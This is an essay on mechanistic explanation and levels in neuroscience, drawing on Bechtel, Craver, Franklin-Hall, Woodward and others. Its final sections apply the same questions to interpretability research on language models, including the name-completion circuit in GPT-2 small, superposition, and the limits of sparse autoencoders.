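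Bechtel finds the most promising clues in research on vision. Neuroscientists recorded from single cells while varying what an animal saw, and found that the cortical area V1 extracts information about edges, V4 about shape and colour, and MT about motion. They also found, unexpectedly, that many cells respond to complex forms and not to simple geometrical shapes, and that some respond to circular motion.

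The resulting vocabulary is only partly new. We would not ordinarily describe seeing a face as extracting edges, but, as Bechtel concedes, everyone already knew that people see colours, shapes and motion. The terms also identify what information an area provides, but not how the area obtains it. "Adding a phosphate group" describes a change from one molecule to another. A comparable description of MT would specify which signals it combines and how, but "extracts motion" does not.

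### Several cognitive levels in one brain

Bechtel wants to find the right terms to describe the level just below behaviour. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, think that a single brain has several cognitive levels, with non-cognitive levels below them. Like Lycan, they hold that every level is both functional and structural, and they describe their account as a mechanistic version of homuncular functionalism.

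To say which levels are cognitive, they define three terms:

- A state *carries information* about something if it reliably correlates with it.
- It *represents* that thing if carrying this information is its function, which requires another part of the system to use the information.
- A system *computes* if it manipulates states by a rule that depends on its inputs, its internal states and differences between portions of the states it manipulates. In the brain, these are mostly differences in how often and when cells fire.

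A level is cognitive to the extent that its components compute over representations in a way that helps explain a cognitive capacity. In Boone and Piccinini's example, cells in V1 respond to lines at particular angles. Groups of these cells form columns that detect edges, the columns make up V1, which computes the boundaries of objects, and V1 works with other areas to represent whole objects. Explanations below the level of cells depend on the flow of particular ions through membranes, and Boone and Piccinini call this level purely biophysical.

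Boone and Piccinini distinguish having a function from having a cognitive function. An ion channel has the function of helping a nerve cell fire, but it does not compute over representations in their sense. Some nerve cells in the gut might meet that condition, by representing how far the gut wall has stretched and computing a response, but this would not help explain a cognitive capacity. Boone and Piccinini do not say in general what it takes to help explain such a capacity, so their criterion presupposes a judgement about psychological relevance.

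Boone and Piccinini's own discussion of ion channels shows why that judgement can be difficult. After a cell fires, blocks in its sodium channels briefly prevent it from firing again, which limits it to about 1,000 spikes a second, or about 20 in 20 milliseconds. A receiving cell that only counted spikes could therefore distinguish at most 21 messages in that time, from zero spikes to 20. This limit might help explain how quickly people can recognise a face. The channels would then be psychologically relevant even though their level is not cognitive by Boone and Piccinini's definition.

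Boone and Piccinini also disagree with Craver about what it means to realise, or carry out, a capacity. Craver treats realisation as a relation between two properties of the same whole, so identifying what realises a capacity does not take us down a level. This resembles Johnson's distinction between identifying a thing and dividing it. For Boone and Piccinini, the organised components at one level realise the capacities of the level above. On their view, an investigator who found how hippocampal cells together form a map would have decomposed the hippocampus and discovered what realises its capacity in one step.

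### One cell at two levels

All these accounts use roles to sort parts into levels. Dewhurst and Isaac agree that we have to identify the roles before the parts. We can divide a grandfather clock into gears, weights and a cabinet, but also into left and right halves, or into metal and wooden parts. We prefer the gears to the halves only because we regard the clock as a timekeeper. Dewhurst and Isaac also argue that roles may sort the same parts in incompatible ways.

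Their example is the firing of a nerve cell. Cell A usually affects cell B by releasing chemicals across a synapse. Mechanists allow causes only within a level, so A and B must be at the same level. But groups of nerve cells also generate an electromagnetic field, which can influence whether a nearby cell fires (*ephaptic coupling*). If the field acts on B, then B and the field are at the same level. However, if A is one of the cells that generate the field, A is at a lower level than the field and therefore lower than B.

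Dewhurst and Isaac state the conflict formally. Let the family Fₓ of a thing *x* be everything connected with it by a chain of part-whole relations, and let its peer group [*x*] be everything connected with it by a chain of interactions. A strict hierarchy requires that nothing belongs to both:

Fₓ ∩ [*x*] = ∅ for every *x*

Cell A breaks this rule. The field is in A's family because A is part of it, and also in A's peer group because A interacts with B, which interacts with the field.

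The objection depends on fields having a role in normal brain activity, which is still disputed. If fields only caused interference between damaged nerves, as they can in the painful facial disorder trigeminal neuralgia, mechanists could assign them to a separate explanation. Dewhurst and Isaac cite evidence that fields influence when neurons spike in healthy tissue. They also cite a 2019 study in which Chiang and colleagues cut through hippocampal tissue to rule out synaptic transmission and found that slow waves of activity still spread across the cut. Researchers believe such waves help consolidate memories.

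Dewhurst and Isaac reject a seemingly simpler counterexample, in which a surgeon talks to a patient while operating on his brain. The two brains contribute as equals to the conversation while the surgeon cuts into a part of the patient, but they say the conversation and the cutting belong to different explanations of what the patient says. By contrast, they argue that synapses and fields may both belong to a single explanation of why a cell fires.

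Mechanists can reply with Craver and Bechtel's analysis, on which any apparent causation between levels is a combination of causation within a level and part-whole relations. Dewhurst and Isaac answer that a defender of either hierarchy can use this analysis to explain away the other. The two hierarchies are then consistent, but neither is uniquely correct. To keep a unique hierarchy, mechanists would need a principled reason to prefer one.

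Physics may provide a reason in this case. If tissue conducts evenly, the voltage at a point outside the cells is approximately a sum over all the patches of membrane that pass current:

*V* = Σ *I*ₙ / (4πσ*r*ₙ)

where *I*ₙ is the current from patch *n*, *r*ₙ is its distance from the point, and σ is the conductivity of the tissue. We can group the patches by cell to get each cell's contribution. A mechanist could therefore say that A affects B in two ways, through the synapse and through its small share of the voltage, and keep both cells at one level. Dewhurst and Isaac regard the field as a collective phenomenon and not a mere aggregate of what individual cells do. The cells do influence one another's currents, and their joint effect is large only when they are in step, but their contributions to the voltage still add.

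If this treatment fails for some other example, the example's parts will still have roles. But a single cell could then be at different depths in two equally correct decompositions, which would weaken the idea that we can measure psychological relevance by counting steps down from the whole person.

### A motion detector smaller than a cell

Anderson's *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* questions the assumption that what a thing can do depends on components at a lower level than itself. His main example is the starburst amacrine cell in the retina, whose branches (dendrites) spread out from the cell body. Each branch signals motion from the cell body towards its tip, but not motion in the opposite direction.

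The branch receives signals from bipolar cells along its length but releases its own signals only near the tip. The bipolar cells respond in turn as a spot of light moves across the retina. Suppose the branch has three inputs whose signals take 20, 10 and 0 milliseconds to reach the tip, and the light takes 10 milliseconds to move from one input to the next. When the light moves outward, all three signals arrive at the tip together, 20 milliseconds after the first input responds. When it moves inward, they arrive at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds, so they reinforce one another less.

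Neighbouring starburst cells inhibit one another, which increases the difference between a branch's responses to inward and outward motion. Inhibition takes effect more slowly than excitation and lasts longer. Light moving inward along a branch has usually passed over a neighbouring cell first, so the neighbour's inhibition arrives early and suppresses the response. Light moving outward excites the branch before the inhibition arrives, and calcium channels in the branch then amplify the signal. This is close to the kind of description Bechtel asked for, since it specifies which signals the branch combines and how their timing matters.

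Anderson argues that the branch itself detects the direction, but much of the mechanism lies outside it. The inhibiting branches of neighbouring cells are at the same level as the branch, and the whole network is at a higher one. The example is also a problem for Craver and Bechtel's definition of levels. If two neighbouring branches inhibit each other, each is a component in the mechanism for the other's selectivity, so each would be at a lower level than the other.

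Anderson therefore distinguishes a system from the mechanism that enables it to do something. The mechanism may be entirely inside the system, as a car's engine is inside the car, or only partly inside it. He calls the relation between the two an *enabling constraint*, in which things at any level give a system a function by changing the probabilities of what its processing will produce. His clearest example is direction-selective ganglion cells, which receive signals from starburst cells. The ganglion cells appear to have no internal means of detecting direction. When experimenters eliminate the starburst cells, the ganglion cells can still fire but lose their preference for one direction.

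Axel Kohler replied that mechanists could redraw the system's boundaries to include everything that contributes, so that the whole network counts as the direction detector. Anderson concedes in his answer, *Functional Attributions and Functional Architecture*, that this is possible, but he objects that it makes the systems in the brain larger and more diffuse, and so makes statements about their functions less precise. The network responds to motion in every direction, and the same connections that help one branch to prefer rightward motion help another to prefer leftward motion. Both philosophers appeal to a 2014 study by Kim and colleagues. Kohler emphasises its model of the distributed network, while Anderson points to passages that attribute the directional preference to individual branches.

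Mechanists could also keep the branch's boundary unchanged and treat the neighbours' signals as inputs. Branches still prefer a direction when drugs block inhibition, so their own structure and the order of their excitatory inputs explain at least some of the preference. For ganglion cells, nearly all of the explanation would concern inputs, because the starburst branches that contact them determine which direction they prefer.

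This reply keeps the nested hierarchy but limits what an investigator can learn by decomposing a part. A ganglion cell's components explain how it fires, and its connections explain why its firing indicates rightward motion. Someone who looked only inside the cell could therefore find working parts at every step without discovering what the cell has to do with motion. A part smaller than a nerve cell can still have a role in seeing movement, as a starburst branch does.

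## The view that lower-level detail explains best, and the dispute over where to stop

In 2003, the philosopher John Bickle argued that the best explanations of behaviour start with molecules inside cells. Neuroscientists can change one kind of molecule in a mouse's brain and see the mouse's memory change, and Bickle took such experiments to explain the behaviour directly. On his view, psychological components may help scientists find the molecules but have no place in the finished explanation.

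### From a molecule to a memory

In *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism*, Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) trace this "ruthless reductionism" to molecular and cellular cognition, a field that began in the early 1990s when neuroscientists learned to alter single genes in mice. In one of its first experiments, Alcino Silva and colleagues deleted the gene for one form of the enzyme calmodulin kinase II. Synapses in the mutants' hippocampus did not strengthen normally, and the mice learned poorly in the water maze.

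Bickle studied what these scientists did and how they described their results. They intervened on a molecule, then measured behaviour in a test their field accepts as a measure of some cognitive function. He concluded that they were reducing cognitive functions directly to molecular pathways. In his view, descriptions of circuits or information processing might help them find a mechanism, but once they had found it, the explanation ran from the molecules, through the anatomical pathways that connect brain cells with muscles, to the behaviour. Weiskopf, in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, calls the general position methodological reductionism, the view that psychological explanations are stopgaps that neuroscientific ones will eventually replace.

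The position looks strongest for consolidation, the process that makes a new memory last. In 1997, Ted Abel, Eric Kandel and colleagues published an experiment on mice with an added gene that partly blocks an enzyme called protein kinase A (PKA) in the hippocampus and other forebrain regions. Each mouse received a shock in a chamber and later returned to it, where a mouse that remembers the shock freezes. An hour after training, the mutants froze about as much as normal mice, but after 24 hours they froze less. In slices of their hippocampus, synapses strengthened normally at first but did not stay strong as long as they should. Kandel's group explained both results by a chain of reactions in which PKA activates a protein called CREB, CREB switches on certain genes, and the resulting proteins keep the synapse strong.

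A psychologist who said the mutants "failed to consolidate" the memory would do little more than name the result. The chain of reactions gives a cause and indicates what a drug would have to change. It also explains why the two tests differed, because an hour-old memory does not yet depend on the new proteins.

However, the same chain would help preserve a memory of any chamber, so it does not explain why the mouse fears this one. Bickle can reply that his explanations include the anatomical pathways that contain the molecules. But describing which cells respond to the chamber, and how they connect to the cells that control freezing, is describing a circuit. This intermediate description is then part of the explanation, not just a means of finding it.

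The experimenters also needed some psychology to interpret the freezing. A mouse might freeze less because it feels less pain or is generally less fearful, but the mice froze normally after an hour, which makes both unlikely. Without this reasoning, they couldn't say that PKA explains *memory*. Weiskopf describes a related difficulty. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for particular events and for one's own past, but Hana Burianova and colleagues found that retrieving any of the three uses a common network that includes the left hippocampus. Someone who classified memories by the tissue involved might merge all three. The finding doesn't rule out a neural classification, since finer measurements could still separate them, but scientists would have to know the psychological distinction to look for a classification that matched it.

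### A picture without levels

Bickle has since changed his position. He, André De Sousa and Silva now think that new tools let neuroscientists move beyond ruthless reductionism. Their main example is research that De Sousa and Silva helped conduct on how mice link two memories.

Mice explored one chamber, A, for ten minutes and a second chamber, B, for ten minutes either five hours or seven days later. Two days after visiting B, they received a mild shock there. Mice that had visited the chambers five hours apart later froze as much in A, where they had never been shocked, as in B. Mice that had visited them seven days apart froze only in B. Neither group froze much in an unfamiliar chamber, so the five-hour group had not simply become afraid of all chambers.

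The proposed explanation is that the cells that store a memory stay easier to excite for some hours. They are therefore more likely to help store the next memory too, and recalling one memory then reactivates the other. A receptor called CCR5 makes these cells less excitable again. The experimenters tested this in several ways:

- They infused a substance that activates CCR5 four hours after the visit to A, an hour before the visit to B. The mice did not link the memories, but they still feared B.
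- They tested mice that lacked the gene for CCR5. These mice linked memories formed two or even seven days apart.
- They fitted mice with tiny microscopes that recorded more than 300 hippocampal cells per animal. In mice without CCR5, the two memories continued to share more cells over longer intervals.
- They gave middle-aged mice, which normally fail to link memories five hours apart, a drug that blocks CCR5. These mice linked the memories again.

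Bickle and colleagues conclude that we should picture an animal as a single system of interacting parts, with molecules inside cells, cells inside circuits and circuits inside the animal, rather than sort those parts into levels. For example, when a nerve cell fires often enough, it switches on certain genes, whose products can affect how the cell fires next time. If we sort the parts into levels, causation seems to run down from the cell to its genes and back up again, whereas on their view one event causes another in the ordinary way.

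They also imagine mice that lack CCR5 but have an artificial device that stops the two memories from sharing cells. The mice would presumably not link the memories. Some philosophers would call this a higher-level mechanism overriding a lower-level one and then puzzle over how it could. Bickle and colleagues see no puzzle, because the cells that the device affects contain the CCR5 pathways.

Their picture still contains parts and wholes, since molecules are inside cells. Markus Eronen (2013) reaches a similar position by a different argument in *No Levels, No Problems*. He argues that neuroscientists need only composition and scale to discuss explanation and causes, not a separate notion of levels. But giving up the word "level" doesn't settle where an explanation should stop. A complete picture of the mouse would include every molecule in it, and someone explaining why it freezes in A has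 to leave most of them out. The explanation that cites shared cells works because it leaves out nearly everything about those cells except that they are shared.

### Whether more detail explains better

In 2013, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued that leaving out detail can reveal the organisation that explains a mechanism's behaviour. They drew on research into patterns of connection that recur in the networks through which genes control one another. One such pattern filters out brief signals. In it, X activates Y, and Z is active only while X and Y are both active. Suppose Y takes ten minutes to become active. Z then stays inactive if X is active for only five minutes, but if X is active for thirty, Z starts after ten and stops when X does.

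A brief signal would also have no effect on three electrical relays connected in the same way, with the same delay. The chemistry of the genes might explain why Y takes ten minutes, but once we know the delay and the connections, it does not help explain why a brief signal has no effect.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied to this kind of argument that mechanists never thought more detail was always better. Only *relevant* detail improves an explanation, they argue, and what counts as relevant depends on exactly what we want to explain. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since both sides can leave out the chemistry if it makes no difference to whether Z ignores brief signals. But the reply requires a test of relevance, and Laura Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists do not have an adequate one.

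### Four models of a nerve cell

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, compares four models of a nerve cell's capacity to release chemical signals at one end when, and only when, it receives such signals at the other.

The textbook model describes membranes, channels and ions. Incoming molecules bind to channels, which open and let sodium into the cell. The resulting change in voltage opens neighbouring channels, and the process repeats along the cell. At the far end, calcium enters, and small sacs inside the cell release their contents.

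Her second model replaces some of these steps with a side effect. Suppose the membrane always vibrates slightly when molecules bind to it, and the vibration affects nothing else. A model that listed binding, then vibration, then calcium entry would have the order right, but the vibration does not cause the calcium to enter. The third model divides the cell into four equal lengths, each of which changes the state of the next, and the fourth describes every atom.

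All four models are accurate and connect input with output through organised parts, but a mechanist wants to accept only the first. An independent theory of causation can deal with the vibration model, so Franklin-Hall concentrates on the models involving quarters and atoms.

The quarters pass most of the tests that Craver proposes for real components. Several kinds of instrument can measure them, experimenters can use them to affect other things, and they exist in healthy cells. They also pass the test of mutual manipulability, because changing what enters a quarter can change what the cell releases, and stimulating the whole cell changes what the quarter does.

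Craver also requires components to have stable properties. Almost anything has some stable properties, so a weak version of this requirement admits the quarters of a cell. Requiring the *most* stable properties would favour fundamental particles over proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall also considers an intermediate version, which requires a component's properties to be stable wherever the behaviour of the whole is stable. This version admits the quarters too, because only the properties that contribute to that behaviour count, and a quarter keeps those for as long as the cell keeps working.

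As a fallback, one could define components as whatever the relevant scientists treat as components. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as one. The definition may pick out the right groups, but it does not explain why they are the right ones.

Her argument assumes that quarters are bad parts, but whether they are depends on what we want to know. Dividing a long nerve fibre into short lengths is a sensible way to calculate how long a signal takes to travel along it, and physiologists' computer models do something similar. To explain why a local anaesthetic stops the signal, we need to refer to the sodium channels, because the drug blocks them. So quarters may be real parts that don't help answer most of the questions physiologists ask. Mechanists would still need a rule for matching parts to questions.

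### Why not continue to the atoms

Many mechanists agree with Bechtel that we should explain what a mechanism does by its immediate components. Franklin-Hall calls this the *cascade view* and makes two objections. First, without a way to tell components from arbitrary pieces, we cannot say which components are immediate. Second, the view looks inconsistent. Mechanists think opening a black box and describing the parts inside improves an explanation. But those parts are black boxes too, so opening them should improve it again, and so on down to physics.

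A fundamentalist, who thinks physics gives the best explanation of everything, can accept that biologists stop decomposing much earlier, perhaps because nobody could follow an explanation in terms of atoms. The cascade view needs a reason for stopping that would still apply if we could calculate anything.

James Woodward holds an *interventionist* account of causes, on which X causes Y if some intervention that changed X would also change Y. On his view, an explanation is better if it answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that this account cannot justify preferring high-level explanations, because it gives either no reason to prefer them or a reason to prefer explanations that are far too abstract.

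Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, replies first that an explanation must show how the effect depends on its causes, and that it isn't enough for the effect to be derivable in principle. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for working out what superconductivity depends on.

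The example shows that having a fundamental theory is not the same as having an explanation. But it does not fully answer the fundamentalist, who can ask whether someone able to write out and follow the whole derivation would still have any reason to stop above the atoms. Woodward's second idea applies to this case too.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's idea is that we can ignore lower-level detail if it makes no difference once we have fixed the right higher-level facts. Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, presents this as a condition for replacing many lower-level variables with a few higher-level ones. Let *L* be the detailed state of a system, *H* a higher-level variable that depends on it, so that *H* = *h*(*L*), and *E* the effect we want to explain. *L* is *conditionally irrelevant* to *E*, given *H*, if for every value *k* of *H* and any two detailed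 states *l* and *l*′ with *h*(*l*) = *h*(*l*′) = *k*,

*E*(*H* = *k*, *L* = *l*) = *E*(*H* = *k*, *L* = *l*′)

where the brackets contain the values that an experimenter sets. Woodward adds that *L* must make a difference to *E* when *H* is not fixed. This excludes details that never mattered in the first place.

Suppose three nerve cells, A, B and C, send signals to a fourth. Each of the three can fire between 0 and 20 times in a tenth of a second, and the fourth cell fires if it receives at least 30 signals in total. The three cells have 21³ = 9,261 possible combinations of counts, but only 61 possible totals. The total determines whether the fourth cell fires, regardless of how many signals each cell sent. The third column of the table shows this for three combinations that all add up to 30.

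| Signals from A, B and C | Total | All signals count equally; threshold 30 | A's signals count double; threshold 40 | All count equally, but A is dead; threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | fires | 40, fires | 20, does not fire |
| 20, 10, 0 | 30 | fires | 50, fires | 10, does not fire |
| 0, 10, 20 | 30 | fires | 30, does not fire | 30, fires |

In the fourth column, A has a stronger connection, so each of its signals counts twice, and the fourth cell needs a weighted sum of 40 to fire. The condition now fails, because the cell sometimes fires at a total of 30 and sometimes does not. We can satisfy the condition again without describing individual channels or molecules, by using the weighted sum 2*a* + *b* + *c*, where the letters are the three counts. Once we know this sum, the remaining detail is irrelevant. The total together with A's count would also work, since these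 determine the weighted sum. We would then need to know what A contributed but not how B and C divided the rest. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, argues that higher-level explanations are often partly independent of lower-level detail in this way.

Other failures would require different information. If the fourth cell responded only to signals that arrived close together, two combinations with the same counts could have different effects, so we would have to include timing. Woodward applies this kind of reasoning to whether explanations should mention only how often nerve cells fire or also when they fire.

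This gives the cascade view a consistent reason to decompose a system at one level and stop at the next. Describing the three cells answers questions that a black-box description could not, such as what would happen if B stopped firing. Describing the channels inside each cell answers further questions about *E* only if the channels can affect the fourth cell without changing the number of signals. If they cannot, following every atom would explain why each cell fired as often as it did, but would add nothing about how *E* depends on the total.

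Real systems rarely meet the condition perfectly. For example, a large enough change to the chemistry around the cells might affect the fourth cell directly. Woodward accepts approximate irrelevance, and he points out that whether the exceptions are small and rare depends on the system, not only on our convenience.

### Whether the rule fixes a stopping point

Woodward's condition is a test of whether a higher-level variable is sufficient, but several variables can meet it at once. The full list of counts meets it trivially, because fixing the list leaves nothing else to vary. A variable with only two values, "enough signals" and "not enough signals", also meets it. This two-valued variable illustrates Franklin-Hall's worry about overshooting. Every detail in it makes a difference to *E*, but "enough" here just means "enough to make the fourth cell fire", which hardly explains the firing.

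Woodward's requirement that an explanation show how the result depends on its causes helps to exclude this variable. Someone can work out how many signals to add or remove to change the result if they know the total and the threshold, but not if they know only that there were enough signals. This is a good reason to prefer the total, but it comes from what we want an explanation to do, not from conditional irrelevance.

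Whether the condition holds also depends on the effect being explained. In the last column of the table, A has died, and we want to know whether the fourth cell would still fire given the same activity in B and C. The three combinations have the same total before the damage, but only the third leaves enough signals for the cell to fire. The original total therefore makes the details irrelevant to whether a healthy system responds, but not to whether it would respond after an injury. The healthy system's response doesn't determine which of these effects we ought to explain.

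In Lycan's invented face recogniser, once the librarian has produced an identification tag, the scanner's code makes no difference to which name comes out. But the scanner still helps explain how the system recognises faces, because it affects which tag the librarian produces. Conditional irrelevance lets us leave a component out when we take the higher-level or later fact as given, but it does not show that the component has no psychologically relevant role in producing that fact.

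The experiments on linked memories illustrate the same point. CCR5 is a cause of how many cells two memories share, whereas individual signals are parts of a total, but we can test both for conditional irrelevance. Bickle and colleagues' imagined experiment would be half of such a test, keeping the number of shared cells low in mice that lack CCR5. The other half would keep the number high while CCR5 was active. If linking depended only on the shared cells in both cases, we could explain why a mouse fears chamber A without mentioning CCR5. We would still need CCR5 to explain why the mouse links memories formed five hours apart but not those formed a week apart, which psychologists also study.

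In their introduction to a collection on levels of explanation, Robertson and Wilson (2024) treat levels as classes of answers to explanatory questions. A lightning strike can explain a bushfire at the level of weather, while a changing climate explains it at the level of climate, and the two answers do not compete. Robertson and Wilson leave open whether such levels depend on our interests. Woodward's condition suggests that they partly do, because we choose which effect to explain. But once we have chosen the effect and a candidate variable, experiments can show whether further detail matters.

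The fundamentalist's rule, by contrast, is to continue to the level of physics whatever the question. Every explanation would then stop at the same point, so we couldn't use the rule to identify which parts of a brain are relevant to recognising a friend and which are relevant to digesting food. To do that, we have to specify the capacity, and usually which facts about it we want to explain. A psychologist who wants to know only whether a healthy system will respond can stop at the total number of signals its cells send, but one who wants to predict what a patient can still do after losing some of those cells has to know which cells sent the signals.

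## What repeated decomposition of neural networks has produced

Researchers can routinely hold one fact about an artificial network fixed while varying the detail beneath it, which is hard to do with a brain. In recent years, they have divided language models into attention heads, learned features and pieces of the weights. We can ask whether these smaller parts still help to explain how a network completes a sentence, whether or not that is a psychological capacity.

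### Three ways of going deeper

"Going deeper" into a network can mean moving to another layer, which isn't decomposition because what an early layer does is a cause of what a later layer does, not a part of it.

Decomposition can also mean describing activity at a finer grain. A researcher might first say that a pattern represents computer code, and later distinguish a pattern for Python from one for HTML. Her categories are then narrower, but she has not found out how the network recognises either language.

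Decomposition differs from both because it identifies the parts that carry out a component's operation, such as the matrices in an attention head. All three kinds of deeper description add detail, but only decomposition can show that a hard task consists of easier ones.

### The circuit for completing a name

Most English speakers would finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small does this. This language model from 2019 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

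To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output along a particular route with the output it would have produced if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered on that route. They worked backwards from the model's output and found a circuit of 26 heads with seven roles.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
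|---|---|
| Previous token heads | copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | signal, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | give the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | bring the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
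| Name mover heads | draw on "Mary" and raise the probability of that name |
| Negative name mover heads | lower the probability of the name they draw on |
| Backup name mover heads | take over if the name movers stop working |

Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. This description is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, with a group of heads assigned to each step.

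The circuit on its own reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name. It was less reliable for predicting the effects of disabling heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model, the two usually had similar preferences for the right name, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which those preferences differed greatly.

Their method also determined in advance what could count as a component. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained other names. This erases information about which name occurs twice but preserves the information that a name should come next, so the analysis excludes heads that only help the model produce a name of some kind. Wang and colleagues also left out the blocks of ordinary units, although the model cannot do the task if all the blocks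 after the first layer are disabled. The circuit therefore explains why the model produces "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it produces a name at all.

### Dividing a head into its matrices

A head's work divides into choosing which positions to draw on and determining what to add. If **x**ᵢ is the list of numbers at position *i*, the head computes a score for drawing on position *j*,

score(*i*, *j*) = (*W*_Q **x**ᵢ) · (*W*_K **x**ⱼ)

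and the higher this is compared with the scores of other positions, the more the head draws on *j*. What it adds to position *i* is then *W*_O *W*_V **x**ⱼ, in proportion. *W*_Q and *W*_K are the query and key matrices, and *W*_V and *W*_O are the value and output matrices.

Wang and colleagues tested the value and output matrices of the name movers separately. They took the list at a name's position, applied the two matrices as if the head had drawn on that position alone, and checked whether the same name was among the five most probable outputs. The name was among them in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98% once the sign was reversed. So these matrices copy or suppress a name regardless of whose it is or what that person did in the sentence.

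Copying a name is simpler than working out who received a drink, so this division is the kind of progress Dennett and Lycan wanted. But the head's selectivity comes largely from other heads. Its query at the end of the sentence contains the signal that the S-inhibition heads wrote there, and when Wang and colleagues replaced that signal, the name movers drew more on the first "John". Similarly, the preference of Anderson's ganglion cells for one direction of motion depends on the cells that send them signals. Studying only the head's own matrices would show that it copies names, but not why it copies the right one.

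A head can also have different functions in explanations of different capacities. Researchers first described induction heads as completing repeated sequences by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". In the name circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how these heads' matrices produce the pointer.

The matrices can be divided further into individual weights. In GPT-2 small, each of a head's four matrices contains 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. A single weight performs an operation, multiplying one number and passing on the result, but its connection with Mary depends on all the other weights. If there are no parts between the matrix and the single weight, the functional explanation ends abruptly at the matrix.

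### Superposition and learned dictionaries

The heads and units that engineers build into a network may also be the wrong components to start with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many units respond to several unrelated things, and that heads do too. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of possible activity instead of its own unit.

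Suppose two units have to represent three features, A, B and C. We can plot the units' joint activity as a point in a plane and assign the features directions 120° apart. To detect a feature, we measure how far the activity extends in its direction and treat negative results as zero.

| Features present | A, B and C before removing negatives | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
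| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when one feature is present, gives weakened results for two and fails for three. It is therefore an efficient use of units if features rarely occur together. But three features share two units, so at least one unit must respond to more than one feature.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activity **x** at one place in a language model. It first computes strengths *f*₁ … *f*ₘ, most of which are zero for any given input, then reconstructs the activity as

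**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

where **b** is a constant and **d**₁ … **d**ₘ are learned directions, which form the dictionary. In a common version, training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second, the *sparsity penalty*, penalises the use of many directions at once. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer directions and reconstruct less accurately. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the text for which its strength is high.

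This procedure divides a state of the network, not an operation. It can show that information about a name is present at some point, but not how the network got it there or what happens to it next. Bechtel's description of a brain area as something that "extracts motion" has the same limitation.

### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic observed *feature splitting*, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken's team. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters in base64, for digits, and for encoded ordinary text.

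The language model was the same in both cases, so no part of it had been split. The larger dictionary separates the inputs more finely, which may be useful if, for instance, the model continues a string differently after a digit than after a letter. But three features don't explain how the model recognises base64 any better than one does.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the categories. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing a blue square with both gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 needs a strength of √2 to give the same result, so the penalty is only about 1.41.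 Training therefore favours the combination even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

David Chanin and colleagues described a related effect, *feature absorption*, in 2024. A dictionary may have a feature that seems to respond to every word beginning with "s" but does not activate on "short". The feature for "short" has absorbed the information about its first letter, so the dictionary can use one feature instead of two. An explanation of the model's spelling that relied on the "begins with s" feature would fail for "short", and the feature's label would not indicate the exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both splitting and absorption in its survey of how sparse autoencoders fail.

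### Decomposing the learned features again

Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features, on the activity in one layer of GPT-2 small. They then compared the dictionaries by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones. A feature added something missing if it improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, and duplicated what was already there if it made the reconstruction worse.

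A larger dictionary can contain new information as well as narrower versions of categories found in a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

Next, they trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It was trained to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 patterns, and it used about four per feature on average. The meta-SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into patterns for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. It split the feature for rugby into several patterns, including ones for sports, words beginning with R, and Ireland.

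To check that such results were intelligible, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's patterns and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the patterns accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

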